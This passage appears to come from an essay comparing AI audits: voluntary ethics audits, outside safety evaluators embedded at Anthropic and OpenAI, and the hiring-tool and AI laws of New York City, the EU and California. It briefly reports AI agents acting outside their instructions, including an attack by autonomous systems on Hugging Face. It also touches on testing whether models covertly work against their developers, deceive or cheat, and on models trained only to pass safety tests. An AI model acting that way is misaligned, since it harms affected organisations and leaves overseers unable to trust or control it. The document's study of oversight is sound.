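AstraZeneca's experience seems fairly typical. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people in seven countries who worked in or around ethics auditing. They found that ethics audits go through much the same stages as financial audits, but tend to be weak at involving the people affected, measuring success and reporting to outsiders. The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and gave other principles little attention. Auditors complained of too few staff, poor data infrastructure and unclear regulations. Most of the interviewees had an interest in ethics auditing succeeding, and so a reason to speak well of it, which makes their complaints fairly credible.

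Voluntary promises are easier to compare across firms if the firms all make the same ones. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, to protect model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their systems could and couldn't do. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.)

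In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero here may have had excellent security for its weights without disclosing it. A high score also does not show that the promise changed anything, because the company may have promised what it was already doing. But the companies made these commitments to reassure the public, and for many of the commitments, the public could not tell whether the companies had kept them.

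### METR at Anthropic

In 2026 AI companies began to promise outsiders far more access than AstraZeneca's auditor had. The promises followed a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, including an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

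Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the first team of independent evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic itself chose METR. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes having no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

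The terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic are generous by the standards of voluntary audits. According to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026), METR has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

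METR's first major findings since the announcement show how much redaction matters. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

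METR had started this work two months before the October announcement, and for this report Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. So this is not yet a fair test of the October terms. METR was at least free to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike AstraZeneca's patients, readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust.

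METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and has set an early warning threshold for the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines its updated review had anticipated. Outside reviewers can apparently get a company to change what it writes about its risks, but that is a smaller change than altering the models.

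Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Money seems to be less of a problem, since METR took no payment for the eleven-week study, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

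The charge of closeness looks weaker now than when Gyges made it in September, before METR contradicted Anthropic over the threshold. The point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, and the government can punish it. If METR finds something bad, it can publish its findings, but Anthropic decides what to do about them.

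### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate task. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
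| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and possibly a second test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz thinks the last of these looks a lot like contract work. The other three are closer to audits, and two of them have published their terms in some detail.

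Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to assess OpenAI's models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. It covers computing costs, equipment and workspace but pays Transluce nothing else. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal models. This ban is a serious limit because OpenAI said these first assessments would focus on models during training and internal use.

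Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

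Transluce's case is the clearest about what happens after a bad finding. Its full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee. This is better than reporting only to the managers whose work is under review, but the terms Transluce lists do not oblige the committee to act on the findings.

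Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter employees from reporting concerns. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

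Mowshowitz is pleased that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Both points seem right. They also illustrate a weakness of voluntary promises, since OpenAI could narrow the pledge within about two months and critics could only complain.

### Are these ethics-based audits?

Outside safety assessments of AI models only partly resemble ethics-based audits. In both, companies invite outsiders to check claims that mostly go beyond what the law requires, although California's frontier AI law now gives some safety promises legal force. The safety assessments cover a much narrower subject. Apollo, for example, is to test claims about whether training gave a model an incentive to subvert its safeguards, which is largely a factual question about a machine. No one in these programmes is assigned to check whether a model treats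 job applicants fairly, or whether the company should build it at all. The assessments are also much more technical than AstraZeneca's audit, since the assessors can run tests on the models themselves.

The baseline is also a problem for safety audits, although people disagree less about whether an AI system should deceive its developers than they do about fairness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "auditing" and "verifying" more confidently than the science supports. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. When a company reports good scores on a safety test, its training may simply have taught the model to do well on the test.

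In the dispute over Anthropic's threshold, METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data, but still concluded only that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. In its separate study of research speed, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

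## Do audits required by law constrain firms better?

### What New York City requires

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that screens people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

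The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of that group the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Black women. The employer must publish the ratios, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission.

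Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. US regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but the law does not adopt it. In another of the city's examples, an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could meet the audit requirement by publishing it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that the law does not require employers to repair a biased tool or stop using it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

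Even so, the law removes a choice that ethics-based audits leave open. The firm in the earlier hiring example could promise equal opportunity without disclosing an impact ratio of 0.6. A New York employer with a covered tool must publish that ratio, whichever definition of fairness it prefers. This baseline is narrow, however, because the required figures do not show how a tool treats qualified applicants or whether it disadvantages older or disabled people.

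The auditor cannot have helped build or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, which have no duties under the law. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had great trouble getting data from employers or vendors.

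### Employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but reverses the weights doesn't. Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered themselves exempt.

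Each employer makes this judgement for itself, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs the score. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied the consequences. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, for up to half an hour each. The searches and a follow-up survey of employers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report.

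The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used a covered tool. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That choice changed how the company hires, but it does not show that the tools were biased or that their replacement was fairer.

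Nearly all the impact ratios in the published reports were above 0.8. This might mean that the tools treated groups fairly evenly, but employers with bad results may also have withheld them. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Not publishing can save an employer money. Wright and colleagues put the maximum cost of non-compliance at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much costlier discrimination case.

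A larger collection of audits had less favorable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

The published ratios may also be too high, because in 83% of the audits the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and there are another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 are women and the tool rejects them all, it selects only 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.6. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might fall below 0.8. If the missing applicants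 resemble the others, the figure is 28%.

Some audits revealed even less. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor made up the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so applicants could learn nothing from the audit about how the tool behaves.

### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. The department relied mainly on complaints, but Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, the period the New York State Comptroller later examined. This is not very surprising, since rejected applicants may not know that an employer used a tool, let alone that the tool needed an audit.

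The Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. In one call, the helpline told the supposed victim to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

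The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to looking for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The department may now enforce the law more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. Better enforcement could get more employers to publish audits, but the law would still have no pass mark.

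### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act does set requirements for "high-risk" systems, on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Before a company sells or uses a high-risk system, its provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the requirements. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

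Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A company that makes hiring software, for example, checks its own procedures and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark. A provider of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied official EU standards or specifications. AI in a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's existing approval process, which often involves an outside assessor.

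In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander and his co-authors interpreted the draft Act as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing under another name. They wanted stronger safeguards where providers assess themselves, and verifiable criteria for the Act's vaguer concepts. Making a principle compulsory does not close the gap Mittelstadt found between the wording people agree on and what it specifically requires.

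Voluntary auditors therefore still have much to check, including compliance with the Act as well as claims that go beyond it. For example, a hiring-software company could pay an outsider to check its self-assessment. The final Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk.

The EU AI Act's penalties are much larger than New York's. A provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For using a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

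But the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, until an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Act's transparency duties still kept their August date (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*), and two new bans started this month (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

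| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Apply since February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Apply since 2 December 2026 |
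| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Although the amendment was partly a retreat, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and extended the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. The extended legal basis could help European auditors avoid the missing data that weakened New York's audits.

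### California enforces a firm's own promises

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law prescribes the topics this framework must cover but lets the developer choose its own commitments.

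This resembles the voluntary principles that Wagner distrusted, except that a firm can now be penalized financially for breaking its promises. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that does not follow its own framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a prohibited false statement. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, reports that only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process. They also exempted false or misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

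The attorney general can sue a developer that promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help make biological weapons and then skips the test. A breach would be much harder to prove if the developer had promised only to "consider appropriate testing", so the law gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days with a reason and the new version still covers the required topics.

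SB 53 does not require an outside audit. An August 2025 draft contained a section on independent third-party audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they do not have to hire any.

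The attorney general therefore has to find violations through published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that whistleblowers can sue if their employer retaliates. Developers also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state, but the public cannot see these. The outside evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI might supply useful evidence, though both companies let them in by choice.

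### How the laws compare

| | New York City | EU high-risk rules | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the baseline? | The city chooses the measures but sets no pass mark | EU law, with details in technical standards | The developer, on topics set by the state |
| Who checks? | An independent auditor hired by the employer | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside assessor | The developer, with no compulsory outside audit |
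| What access does the checker get? | Whatever data the employer and vendor supply | Providers see their own systems; authorities can demand documents and sometimes source code | Outside evaluators have no right of access |
| Who sees the result? | Anyone who can find it on the employer's website | Authorities see the technical documents; the public sees much less | The public sees frameworks and model reports; some risk reports are confidential |
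| What is the main sanction? | Up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |

For hiring tools, the EU will have far larger fines than New York but, unlike New York, won't require an outside auditor. It is hard to say whether the fines or the auditor matters more. A large fine does little if nobody discovers the violation. An outside auditor might discover it, but the audit does little if the employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool.

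These laws also do less for individuals than Wagner might have hoped, because none of them gives a person harmed by an AI system a new right to damages. New Yorkers keep their existing rights to sue for discrimination, and a published audit might give them evidence. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that, since January 2026, an Illinois employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that has a discriminatory effect in covered employment decisions. But Illinois does not require employers to publish bias audits, so a rejected applicant may struggle to prove that effect. Combining New York's published ratios with the Illinois ban would work better than either does alone.

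### What law adds, and where it runs out

The main advantage of law is that a firm cannot release itself from a legal duty. OpenAI could narrow its pledge on outside access, but a New York employer must still have a covered tool audited every year it uses it. Employers may not comply, however. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tools.

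New York's law was badly enforced, but it still forced employers to publish 116 audits that outsiders could compare and criticise. Researchers could then expose the audits' random test data and missing applicants. Nobody outside AstraZeneca can examine its voluntary audit in this way. Researchers still cannot tell whether discrimination has fallen in New York, because they do not know which employers use covered tools or what happened before the audits began.

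Floridi came to put his hopes in law, but governments can also delay or weaken their promises. The EU postponed its rules for hiring tools by 16 months. Connecticut's new law on such tools, due to take effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants but no bias audits. Companies that might once have used ethics to avoid legislation can instead lobby over the definitions in it, as Groves and colleagues found in New York.

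The law also does not cover some harmful conduct. California's framework duties concern catastrophic risks, so they do not require a developer to check whether its model treats job applicants fairly. In New York, the "culture fit" tool could have an impact ratio of 1.0 for every group and still reject people for reasons unrelated to the job. An ethics-based auditor could ask whether an employer should score people for culture fit at all, but the employer could ignore the answer.
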